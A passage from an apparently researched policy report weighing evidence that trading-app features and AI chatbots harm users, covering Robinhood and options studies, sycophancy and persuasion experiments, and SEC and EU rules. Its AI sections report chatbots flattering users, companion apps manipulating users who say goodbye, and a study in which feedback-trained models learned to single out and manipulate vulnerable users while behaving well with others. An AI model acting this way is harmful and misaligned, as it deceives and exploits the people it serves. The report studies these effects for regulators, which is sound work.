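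The researchers also checked for eight warning signs of behavior resembling problem gambling, such as averaging more than one trade a day, often trading at night, or investing while at least 90 days behind on a debt. On high-feature apps, 5.6 percent of customers showed three or four signs, compared with 0.21 percent on low-feature apps. Without CFD traders, the figure for high-feature apps fell to 1.5 percent. Customers with five or more signs were 64 percentage points more likely to have a large loss than customers with none, and 54 percentage points more likely after the researchers accounted for products.

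This is a good way to find customers in trouble, but it is less useful for showing what caused the trouble. Constant trading gives people more chances to sell at a loss, but people may also trade more to win back money they have lost.

### The stocks that Robinhood's customers rushed to buy

American researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of a single feature. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used data from a website that recorded how many Robinhood customers held each stock between May 2018 and August 2020. For each day, the researchers picked out the 0.5 percent of stocks whose number of holders had grown fastest, which gave them about ten stocks a day and almost 5,000 buying surges in all.

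Over the next 20 trading days, these stocks returned an average of 4.7 percent less than the researchers' benchmark predicted. The shortfall was larger after more extreme surges. It averaged 1.8 percent across all cases in which the number of holders rose by at least 10 percent in a day, and 19.6 percent across the 45 cases in which the number rose by at least 750 percent.

The researchers think the buying itself helped cause the poor returns. A rush of orders can push up the price of a small company's shares, and the price then falls back when the rush ends. Consistent with this, they found poor returns after surges in buying for companies worth less than $1 billion, but not for larger ones.

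The study examined the app's "Top Movers" list to see whether its design contributed to the surges. Many financial websites list winners and losers separately and give the winners more prominence, but Robinhood mixed them in a single list of 20 stocks. If the list affected customers, they should have bought big losers more heavily than other small investors did, and they did.

Robinhood left companies worth less than $300 million off the list, which allowed an even better test. A company worth $310 million could appear after a large price movement, while a similar company worth $290 million could not. Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood customers were more likely to buy stocks just above the cutoff than those just below it. Neither the product nor the type of customer changes abruptly at $300 million, so the list is the likely cause.

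This shows that the list changed what people bought. However, the 4.7 percent figure was measured after surges of every kind, including any that began on Reddit. About 73 percent of the surges coincided with heavy buying by small investors in general. To attribute losses to the list, a regulator would need to show that the purchases the list prompted did badly, for instance by applying the same cutoff test to returns.

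There is also reason to doubt that Robinhood's customers did badly overall. *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd* (Welch, 2022) combined their holdings into one portfolio, weighted toward the stocks that more customers held. From mid-2018 to mid-2020, this portfolio had good timing and positive alpha, meaning it returned more than its risk would explain. Customers had added to their holdings during the crash of March 2020 and gained when the market recovered. Barber and colleagues also found that Robinhood customers' aggregate performance was not reliably different from zero.

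These results are compatible with the herding losses because most of the crowd's portfolio was in large, heavily traded companies. More than 645,000 customers held Apple in August 2020, so a rush into some tiny company would barely affect the total. But the crowd's good performance doesn't mean that most customers did well. The data did not show individual portfolios or how much money anyone had in each stock, according to the UCLA Anderson Review's account of Welch's research, so someone could have owned one share of a stock that rose and a thousand shares of one that fell.

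### Losses on options

The evidence of losses is stronger for options than for shares. In *Losing is Optional*, de Silva, So and Smith (2022) used exchange records from 2010 to early 2021 that identify the type of trader behind each order. They studied trading around companies' earnings announcements because ordinary investors crowd into options then. These investors lost 5 to 9 percent of the money they put into options around an average announcement, and 10 to 14 percent when the market expected the announcement to cause a large price swing. The researchers estimate that ordinary investors lost about $3 billion in total.

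Ordinary investors lost money in three ways. First, options become expensive before an announcement because everyone expects the share price to jump, and investors paid more than the eventual jumps justified. Second, they paid very wide spreads. If a market maker buys an option at $1.80 a share and sells it at $2.20, a fair price is about $2.00. A customer who buys the option on 100 shares pays $220 for something worth about $200, and immediately loses about 9 percent. De Silva and colleagues estimate that investors lost about this much to the spread before the announcements with the largest expected swings. Third, many investors held on after the announcement while the options continued to lose value.

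The researchers had no direct record of who was an ordinary investor, so they used the exchange's category for customers who place no more than 390 options orders a day on average. That category also includes some small professional firms. They think including these firms makes their estimates of investors' mistakes too low, if anything.

Market makers, which pay brokers for orders, were the main winners from these trades. Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya (2023), in *Retail Trading in Options and the Rise of the Big Three Wholesalers*, found that ordinary investors' share of American options trading had recently passed 60 percent. Three firms supplied nearly 90 percent of the payment for order flow. They also found that retail options trading dropped significantly when brokers' platforms went down.

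None of this shows that app features caused the losses. De Silva and colleagues' records begin three years before Robinhood's founding and don't show which app anyone used. The rush into options was concentrated in companies that the media had covered before the announcement, which suggests that attention drives it. A notification about upcoming earnings might well have the same effect, but that would have to be tested separately.

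### What customers gained

Any estimate of harm also has to consider what people would have done without the apps. In the first four months of 2021, British customers opened more than a million accounts with four trading apps, nearly twice as many as with all other retail investment platforms combined. Some of these people would otherwise have kept their money in cash. Over the ten years to January 2025, the main index of large American companies returned about 187 percent and its British counterpart about 21 percent, so staying out of the market could also leave people worse off.

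Some customers might otherwise have bet online, and for them even an app full of prize draws could be an improvement. Gathergood and colleagues cite research in which about 90 percent of British gamblers lost money over a year. On the high-feature apps, 45 percent of the customers who sold investments made a gain overall.

IOSCO adds that extra trading could make markets more liquid, so that people can buy and sell easily without moving the price, and could lower trading costs for everyone. The evidence is mixed. Barber and colleagues cite Ozik, Sadka and Shen, who found that the surge in small investors' trading during the pandemic generally narrowed spreads, and Eaton and colleagues, who found that liquidity improved when outages kept Robinhood's customers out of the market.

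Most of these benefits come from free trades, small minimum investments and a simple app, all of which a regulator could keep while removing the confetti. But removing a feature could lose a benefit if the feature brings in people who would never otherwise have invested, as Robinhood's free share may have done. The FCA's records can't show how many such people there were.

Engagement features can also encourage caution, as the badges for safe portfolios did in the French experiment. A ban on all badges would prevent brokers from using them to reward customers for spreading their savings across many companies.

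### How much proof each remedy needs

The evidence a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. Requiring firms to run randomized tests and share the results places almost no burden on customers, so a reasonable suspicion should be enough. The correlations in the FCA's records easily meet that standard. To make a broker tell customers that it earns more when they trade, a regulator only has to show that this is true, which it can do from the broker's accounts.

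Enforcing a general duty toward customers requires somewhat more evidence, but not proof that a particular feature caused a loss. Gathergood and colleagues argue that firms must meet the Consumer Duty whether their features cause poor returns or attract people who would have had poor returns anyway. The duty requires firms to consider the needs of their actual customers and to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A firm whose own records show that a tenth of its customers suffer large losses can hardly claim that further large losses are unforeseeable.

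A design ban should rest on causal evidence about the specific feature, because it applies to every firm and every customer. The simulated-app trials provide causal evidence of how points and notifications affect behavior, and the $300 million cutoff provides it for the "Top Movers" list. The evidence of financial loss is weaker. How much that matters depends on what customers would give up under a ban. Modest evidence might justify removing confetti, which customers don't need, but a price alert can give them useful information.

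A regulator can restrict a product without settling the argument about features. It needs to know how ordinary buyers fare, and they have done badly with CFDs and with options around earnings announcements. The FCA already caps leverage on CFDs at levels ranging from 5 to 1 for shares to 30 to 1 for major currencies. A regulator considering tighter limits would still want to know where customers would go instead, since an unregulated website could be worse.

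Compensation for individual customers is the hardest to justify. A good trial might show that a feature raised the share of customers with large losses from 9 to 10 percent. Of every ten customers with large losses, nine would have had them without the feature, and the trial could not identify which one was harmed by it.

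## Testing whether AI assistants change what users believe and do

A chatbot has no plain version to test against, as a trading app does, so most researchers give one model two sets of hidden instructions, one telling it to take the user's side and one telling it not to. They randomly assign people to one version or the other. These experiments can measure how flattery affects people, but they are weaker evidence about approval tuning, which may produce more or less flattery than the instructions do.

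### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people who ask a chatbot about a conflict. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. People whose chatbot endorsed their behavior rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. Afterwards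 they wrote to the other person, and 50 percent of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

However, the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The one-point gap could therefore come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. The researchers had considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

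A later experiment did include a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested 1,099 people and found that a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but this finding suggests that the critical chatbot caused part of the gap they observed.

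It is also hard to tell how many people the flattery harmed. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some participants may have done nothing wrong and been right not to apologize. The researchers measured intentions just after the chat and did not check whether anyone made up with the other person.

### Advice on decisions about money and work

None of those participants formed a view without a chatbot, so the experiments can't show whether people would have been better off without advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included that comparison. Its 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or sharing money with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first chatted for about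 three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more supportive.

Even the ordinary chatbot was flattering by the researchers' measure, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the user's first leaning. One would expect this to strengthen those leanings. Suppose that, without a chatbot, people who lean toward the stock fund put $70 of their $100 into it and people who lean away put in $30. A chatbot that reinforced everyone's first leaning would widen that $40 gap.

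The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations on average. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer. Both effects are small, but 82 percent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the gap would widen.

The more supportive chatbot narrowed the gap less, so flattery did some harm, but the gap was no wider than with no chatbot. This is most likely because both versions told people things they hadn't considered, which outweighed the effect of the encouragement.

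In these tasks, a flattering assistant was better than no assistant but worse than a less flattering one, so whether it is harmful depends on the alternative. Someone deciding whether to restrict access to assistants needs the comparison with no assistant, but the comparison with a less flattering assistant matters more for a rule about approval tuning.

The result may not apply to quarrels or other personal troubles. Few people are attached to their first guess about a tax bill, and the conversations lasted only minutes. Someone who has spent a month deciding to leave a partner may be more interested in the encouragement than in the counterarguments.

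### Weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others had none. For the neutral version, a model drafted each reply and a second pass removed validating language. That version is probably the closest chatbot equivalent so far to the plain trading app.

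Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering chatbot became 0.37 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 points versus 5.70. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. A drop in satisfaction of that size would move a person from the middle of the neutral group to about the 42nd percentile.

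The flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. Its effect on their emotional well-being did not differ from that of the other chatbots. The result on social satisfaction needs replication because the researchers had classed that outcome as exploratory in advance. They had also chosen topics where flattery was likely to matter, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. However, the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, and a product with memory might have stronger effects.

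A longer trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation: personal, non-personal or on any topic the user chose.

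People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more emotionally by the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so chatting may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The associations were also small, with a coefficient on daily use of 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5).

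Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks. Because every participant used a chatbot, the study can't show whether chatbot use caused either change. The holidays or the time of year could have caused them instead.

The randomized part of the trial is more informative about design. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people assigned text. Yet the voice group was less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment creates the same difficulty as adjusting for CFDs in the British account records. If the voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, the adjustment removes part of the harm from the estimate.

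Longer observational studies are no more conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion app, for about a year and linked sustained companionship with lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey, and they chose how much to use the app.

Some users probably benefit from companion chatbots. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but on most days people who had just used the chatbot were less lonely than the controls. The experiment showed short-term relief among people who completed all seven days, which doesn't rule out harm from months of use. Still, a rule that made companion chatbots cold or hard to reach could deprive lonely people of that relief.

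### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye is close to a feature that researchers can switch on and off. A reply that delays the user's departure works against an intention the user has just stated. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) also found the goodbye a convenient moment to audit. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, they had GPT-4o play the user in short conversations on six companion apps, say goodbye 200 times on each, and record the replies.

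On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its engineers have openly tuned chatbots for longer conversations. An auditor therefore can't tell from farewells alone which firms tune for engagement.

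To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. It answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

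| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
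| Plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Some people stayed to argue or to be polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave.

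The hint was the most effective reply, but it did not make people significantly more likely to say they would quit or warn others. Firms might therefore drop the clingy messages that annoy customers and keep the hint, which holds them longest. A regulator who relied on complaints would probably miss the hint.

The measured harm is only 82 seconds. For someone who says goodbye once a day, that would add up to about eight hours a year if the hint never lost its effect. The effect probably would fade, at least when the promised news turned out to be dull, but the experiment couldn't test this because nobody heard the hint more than once. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Neither experiment tested how it affects someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

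Many users also never trigger such a reply. In three sets of chatbot data De Freitas and colleagues examined, 11.5 to 23 percent of conversations included a farewell, although the share was higher in long ones.

### Persuasion through information

A chatbot can also change what people believe by arguing with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed each model to move participants toward a given position, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

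Telling a model to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, a 27 percent increase. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values were less effective. Personalizing the argument with details about the user added only about 0.4 points. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

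These claims were often wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Accuracy seems to fall as models put more information into their answers. But the falsehoods themselves didn't seem to persuade people, since telling one model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

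Hackenburg and colleagues also tuned models for persuasion, much as Chai tuned its models for engagement, but they used a reward model that predicted which reply would change the user's mind. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, which had already been through extensive training.

About 40 percent of the persuasive effect remained a month later, so a 10-point change would shrink to about four points. That is a lasting effect by the standards of this research, though the researchers measured stated opinions and did not check how people voted. The participants were paid and spent an average of nine minutes discussing politics. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than skilled humans in a contest that included elite debaters and four world champions.

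An approval-tuned assistant isn't normally trying to persuade users of a particular position, so these results apply more directly to a firm that instructs its assistant to sell something. For such a firm, a rule against flattery or the use of personal data would not restrict the most effective technique. An auditor could instead count the factual claims in a sample of conversations and check whether they are accurate.

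### What users prefer

Approval tuning gives people more of what they like, so its effects depend on whether they like answers that serve them badly. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had received flattering replies rated them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would use the model again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did were more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that it understood them, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

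Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot was already flattering, so users may want validation only up to a point. They may also want less of it when estimating a tax bill than when discussing a marriage. If so, approval tuning should cause the most trouble in personal advice, and tests that use only factual questions would understate the problem.

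Users can't be relied on to notice when an assistant is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most could not tell the two apart, and both got high ratings for helpfulness and reliability.

In the worst case, a model learns which users it can exploit. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models identified them and behaved properly with everyone else. The study used models that are now old, and it did not test them on real people.

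Later research has found plenty of flattery in real products but has not shown that these products target vulnerable users in this way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who came to harm while using chatbots. In 37.5 percent of its messages, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. Without similar records from users who came to no harm, it is unclear how unusual this flattery was or whether it caused the delusions.

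Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. They found that the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot and that sycophancy was not rising steadily in newer models. These results are reassuring about average sycophancy up to the spring of 2026, and they are more recent than those of Cheng and colleagues, who tested models available in mid-2025. But standard opening messages would not reveal behavior that a model shows only to lonely or delusional users. To find it, an auditor would have to play both vulnerable and ordinary users in long conversations.

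### A trial of approval tuning

Most of the experiments described above created flattery by instructing the model to flatter. A regulator who wants to know what approval tuning does should compare two models that differ only in that tuning. Only the developer can supply such models. The design below borrows from the trading-app trials and uses household finances because some financial choices are clearly better than others.

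The test compares three groups. The first uses the assistant as the developer intends to release it. The second uses a version with the same base model and the same training for accuracy and safety, but it wasn't rewarded for giving answers that users like. A model with no feedback training would be a poor comparison because it would barely work as an assistant. The third group gets the same written information as the others but no assistant. The two chatbots look identical, and participants don't know which they have.

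**Decision task.** Over two weeks, participants complete six 20-minute sessions. In each one they face a choice, such as which of three loans to take or whether to buy an extended warranty. They state a first preference, talk to the assistant for as long as they like, and then decide. Good decisions earn a small bonus. Some options have a tempting headline price and a large fee further down, so many people will initially prefer a bad option that a flattering assistant could endorse.

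Participants can leave the chat at any point for a competing task, taken from the British trading-app trial, that pays a penny for each string they type. If approval tuning makes conversations longer without improving decisions, the extra time will appear as lost typing income.

Four weeks after the last session, participants choose among three savings offers for a real $20 bonus, without any assistant. The main outcome, which the regulator names in advance, is the share who fail to pick the best offer. An assistant that praised people for choosing an offer on its headline rate alone will have taught them little about checking for fees.

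**Sample.** Suppose that half the people who used the version without approval tuning choose badly, and the regulator wants to detect an 11 percent increase, which means a rise from 50 to 55.5 percent. For the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.497}{0.055^2} \approx 1{,}290$$

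where *p*₁ is 0.50 and *p*₂ is 0.555. Ibrahim and colleagues lost about 16 percent of their chatbot users over three weeks. This trial lasts twice as long, so it would be prudent to plan for 20 percent. That means recruiting about 1,610 people per group, or 4,840 in all. At $12 an hour for two and a half hours each, their time would cost about $145,000, not counting bonuses.

The required sample size depends heavily on how many people choose badly without approval tuning. If only 20 percent do, an 11 percent relative increase is 2.2 percentage points, and each group needs about 5,400 people at the end of the trial. A short pilot would help the regulator avoid a trial with too few people or choices that are too easy.

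People with low financial literacy are the obvious subgroup to name in advance, because they responded so strongly to the leaderboard in Britain. Measuring an 11 percent effect among them alone takes 1,290 of them in each group. Showing that approval tuning affects them more than other people takes about 5,200 people per group, if they make up half the sample and the effect differs by 5.5 points between the two halves.

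The regulator should confirm that the two assistants differ in how much they flatter. Participants could rate their chatbot on *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire that separated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy by more than two standard deviations. Two versions of a commercial assistant would probably differ far less, and the questionnaire might miss the difference. The regulator would therefore be wise to also measure how often each version endorses a participant's wrong first choice in the transcripts. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so the developer should ideally train each version more than once.

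If both assistants lead to better choices than the written information and the approval-tuned one helps less, the regulator has a case against the tuning but not for keeping people away from assistants. If choices are equally good but people with the approval-tuned version earn less from typing, the tuning takes up their time. If neither outcome differs, the developer has useful evidence in its favor on money decisions, but the trial would have to be repeated with personal dilemmas before anyone could apply the result to them.

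## Finding what the firm is rewarded for

A trial can show that a feature makes customers trade more or choose badly, but not why the firm built it or whether the firm would replace it with something similar after a ban. To find that out, a regulator has to look for a conflict of interest, where the firm gains from something that may be bad for its customers. With a broker, the regulator would start by looking at its revenue.

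### A broker's revenue as customers trade more

Suppose market makers pay a broker an average of 25 cents for each order. The figure is invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with any other. If *N* customers each place *t* orders a year and each order brings in *p*, the broker's yearly revenue is

$$R = N \times t \times p$$

The table compares what such a broker earns from one customer in a year with what it would earn under two other ways of charging.

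| Orders per month | Payment for order flow, 25 cents an order | Flat fee, $1 a month | 0.25% a year on a $5,000 account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3 | $12 | $12.50 |
| 2 | $6 | $12 | $12.50 |
| 5 | $15 | $12 | $12.50 |
| 20 | $60 | $12 | $12.50 |

The regulator should look at how revenue changes down each column. Only the first broker earns more when its customer trades more. The other two have different incentives. The SEC's proposed rule *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) gives the example of a firm that charges a percentage of assets, which has a reason to persuade clients to move money from a workplace retirement plan into its own accounts.

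Now suppose the first broker has a million customers who each place two orders a month, so it earns $6 million a year. It starts awarding points for trades. If trading rose by 39 percent, as in Ontario's simulation, the broker would earn an extra $2.34 million a year. Ontario's points were worth a twelfth of a cent per trade, so they would cost the broker about $28,000. The points would pay for themselves even if they raised trading by only 1 percent.

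Revenue can also rise without any extra trading. If an options order pays 50 cents and a share order 25 cents, a broker that gets customers to switch half their orders from shares to options earns 50 percent more from the same number of orders. A regulator therefore needs each product's revenue per order as well as total revenue.

These calculations establish a motive, but they aren't evidence of harm.

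### The SEC's proposal

The SEC voted 3–2 in July 2023 to propose its rule on predictive data analytics, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Predictive data analytics is software that finds patterns in large amounts of data to predict, for example, which customers will respond to a message. The rule would have required brokers and investment advisers to search their own software for conflicts of interest and deal with the serious ones.

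The rule covered much more than that. It applied to any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". This included large language models, app features that nudge people to trade, and even a spreadsheet that uses past returns to suggest how to divide a client's savings. The SEC left out tools that only inform people, such as a page showing an account balance, and chatbots that only handle chores like resetting passwords. A chatbot that also suggested investments would have been covered.

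The rule also left out back-office work, including order routing, so it would not have governed a broker's choice of market maker. But it did cover the effect of market makers' payments on software design, because the SEC counted software as serving the firm's interest if it encouraged extra trading that earned the firm more money, including payments from the company that executed the trades.

The rule would have applied whether or not the firm was making a recommendation, so Robinhood could not have escaped it by calling itself a self-directed broker.

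A firm would first have had to identify any conflict of interest, which the SEC defined as the use of technology that "takes into consideration" an interest of the firm or its staff, however small that interest's influence. The firm would then have had to determine whether the conflict put its own interest ahead of investors' interests and, if so, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect.

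The SEC meant the second step to spare harmless conflicts. Suppose software sends customers a message to "hold steady" in a falling market, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning money. That is a conflict because the software uses withdrawals as a proxy for the firm's revenue. But the SEC thought the firm could reasonably conclude that the message also served customers if it was mainly meant to stop them from overreacting. By contrast, software that hides a good investment because the fee would be too small puts the firm's interests first.

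Eliminating a conflict meant ending the practice or removing the firm's interest from the factors the software used. Replacing revenue with a measure that tracks it would not count. A firm could instead neutralize the conflict by leaving its interest in the software and adding a counterweight that stopped that interest from biasing the result.

A counterweight can be harder to get right than it sounds. Imagine an app that ranks funds by this score:

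$$\text{score} = a \times \text{benefit to customer} + 0.5 \times \text{revenue to firm}$$

Fund A has a benefit of 5.0 and earns the firm nothing. Fund B has a benefit of 4.6 and a revenue of 1. With *a* at 1, B scores higher, 5.1 to 5.0, although A is better for the customer. Doubling *a* puts A ahead, 10.0 to 9.7. But if B's benefit were 4.8, B would still score higher, 10.1 to 10.0. Raising *a* works only when the difference in benefit is large enough, so a regulator would have to know which funds the firm had tested it on. Setting the weight on revenue to zero avoids the problem.

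The SEC wanted firms to test their software before launch, before any material change, and periodically after that. It suggested running the software with and without the factor that favors the firm and comparing the results. It also warned about drift, in which a model's behavior changes after launch because the data it receives differ from its training data. A firm that couldn't tell what its model was relying on would still have had to comply, which might have meant adding features that explain the model's outputs, restricting how staff used it, or no longer using it.

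### Objections, and the withdrawal

Critics had a good case that the rule was too broad. A small adviser with no interest in nudging anyone would have had to list its planning spreadsheets, test them and write down the results. Even a firm that found no conflicts would have needed written policies and a yearly review. The SEC replied that simple tools needed only simple checks, which would have reduced the work but not eliminated it.

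The SEC acknowledged that a firm might struggle to know what was in a large language model that had learned from the entire internet. It asked whether it should exempt very large datasets when a firm had no reason to think they favored the firm's interests.

The proposal also departed from the usual American approach, which often lets a firm keep a conflict of interest if the firm discloses it. In a 2021 letter to the SEC, Robinhood argued that investors can deal with conflicts that firms adequately disclose. The securities industry's main trade association generally opposed new rules on digital engagement practices.

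The SEC gave several reasons why disclosure would not be enough. Software can spread a conflict to all of a firm's customers faster than the firm can explain it. Some models are so complex that the firm may not understand the conflict well enough to describe it. More information also doesn't always help when the problem is psychological. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, stressed how well models could now make predictions about individuals, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Proposes Predictive Data Limitations* (2023). The SEC also pointed out that the law already required firms to eliminate some conflicts, such as sales contests for particular securities.

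The SEC had an example of the harm it feared. In a case that Charles Schwab settled in 2022, the SEC alleged that the company's automated advice service, advertised as free of advisory fees, kept a preset share of clients' money in cash because this guaranteed revenue to a related company. But the allegation was about a failure to disclose, so a critic could reply that better disclosure would have solved the problem.

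A narrower rule would have met much of the objection about breadth. The SEC considered an alternative that would have covered only brokers' use of technology in interactions without a recommendation. Trading apps had relied on the regulatory gap around such interactions, and the narrower rule would not have covered advisers who use spreadsheets.

The SEC never adopted either version. On June 12, 2025, under a new chair, Paul Atkins, it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop* links the withdrawals to the Trump administration's wider effort to undo its predecessor's rules. The withdrawal notice, the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that the agency does not intend to issue final rules on these subjects and would need a new proposal to do so. The SEC does not dispute in the notice that the conflicts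 exist. But no firm ever had to comply with the rule, so there is no record of what compliance would have cost or whether neutralizing a conflict works in practice.

### Europe's ban on payment for order flow

The European Union banned the payment instead. Article 39a of its Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation forbids brokers acting for ordinary investors from accepting money for sending orders to a particular trading venue or firm. JD Supra's *How does revised MiFIR address PFOF?* (2024) explains that the ban also protects "opt-in" professional clients.

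The EU's ban on payment for order flow took effect on March 28, 2024, but Germany used a temporary exemption that let its brokers keep taking the payments for domestic customers' orders until June 30, 2026. The ban has applied there too since July 1, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin outlines key dos and don'ts for neobrokers after the PFOF ban* (2026). Finance Magnates' *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold* reports that no other member state had used the exemption.

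Three weeks later BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, published a notice about ways around the ban. It named three arrangements that it considers impermissible, and it looks at their economic substance, according to PwC Legal's *Germany's PFOF ban is now fully in force* (2026). In one, a trading venue in the same group as the broker collects a fee far above its running costs, and the profit goes to the broker. PayTechLaw's *The PFOF ban comes into force* points out that the banned payments used to go to the same place. Brokers also can't avoid the ban by having the customer choose the venue.

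Critics of the ban think it will leave investors worse off. City AM's *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that market makers compete for these orders and often offer slightly better prices than exchanges. It adds that Britain's FCA, which banned the practice more than a decade ago, is reviewing its position. A regulator could test whether customers do get better prices by comparing the prices of similar orders before and after July 2026.

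The ban's more basic limitation for app design is that it addresses the broker's reason to favor one market maker over another, but not necessarily its reason to want more trades. Trade Republic, a large German trading app, now charges customers a €1 settlement fee for an ordinary order and €2 if they choose the venue, according to Finance Magnates. Unless those fees only cover costs, the company still earns more when customers trade more. A visible fee may at least make customers hesitate, as the FCA's researchers suspected it did in their trial. To remove the broker's reason to encourage trading, a regulator would have to push the broker toward something like the flat fee in the table above.

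### What went wrong with GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how an assistant can start working against its users without anyone paying for that result. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

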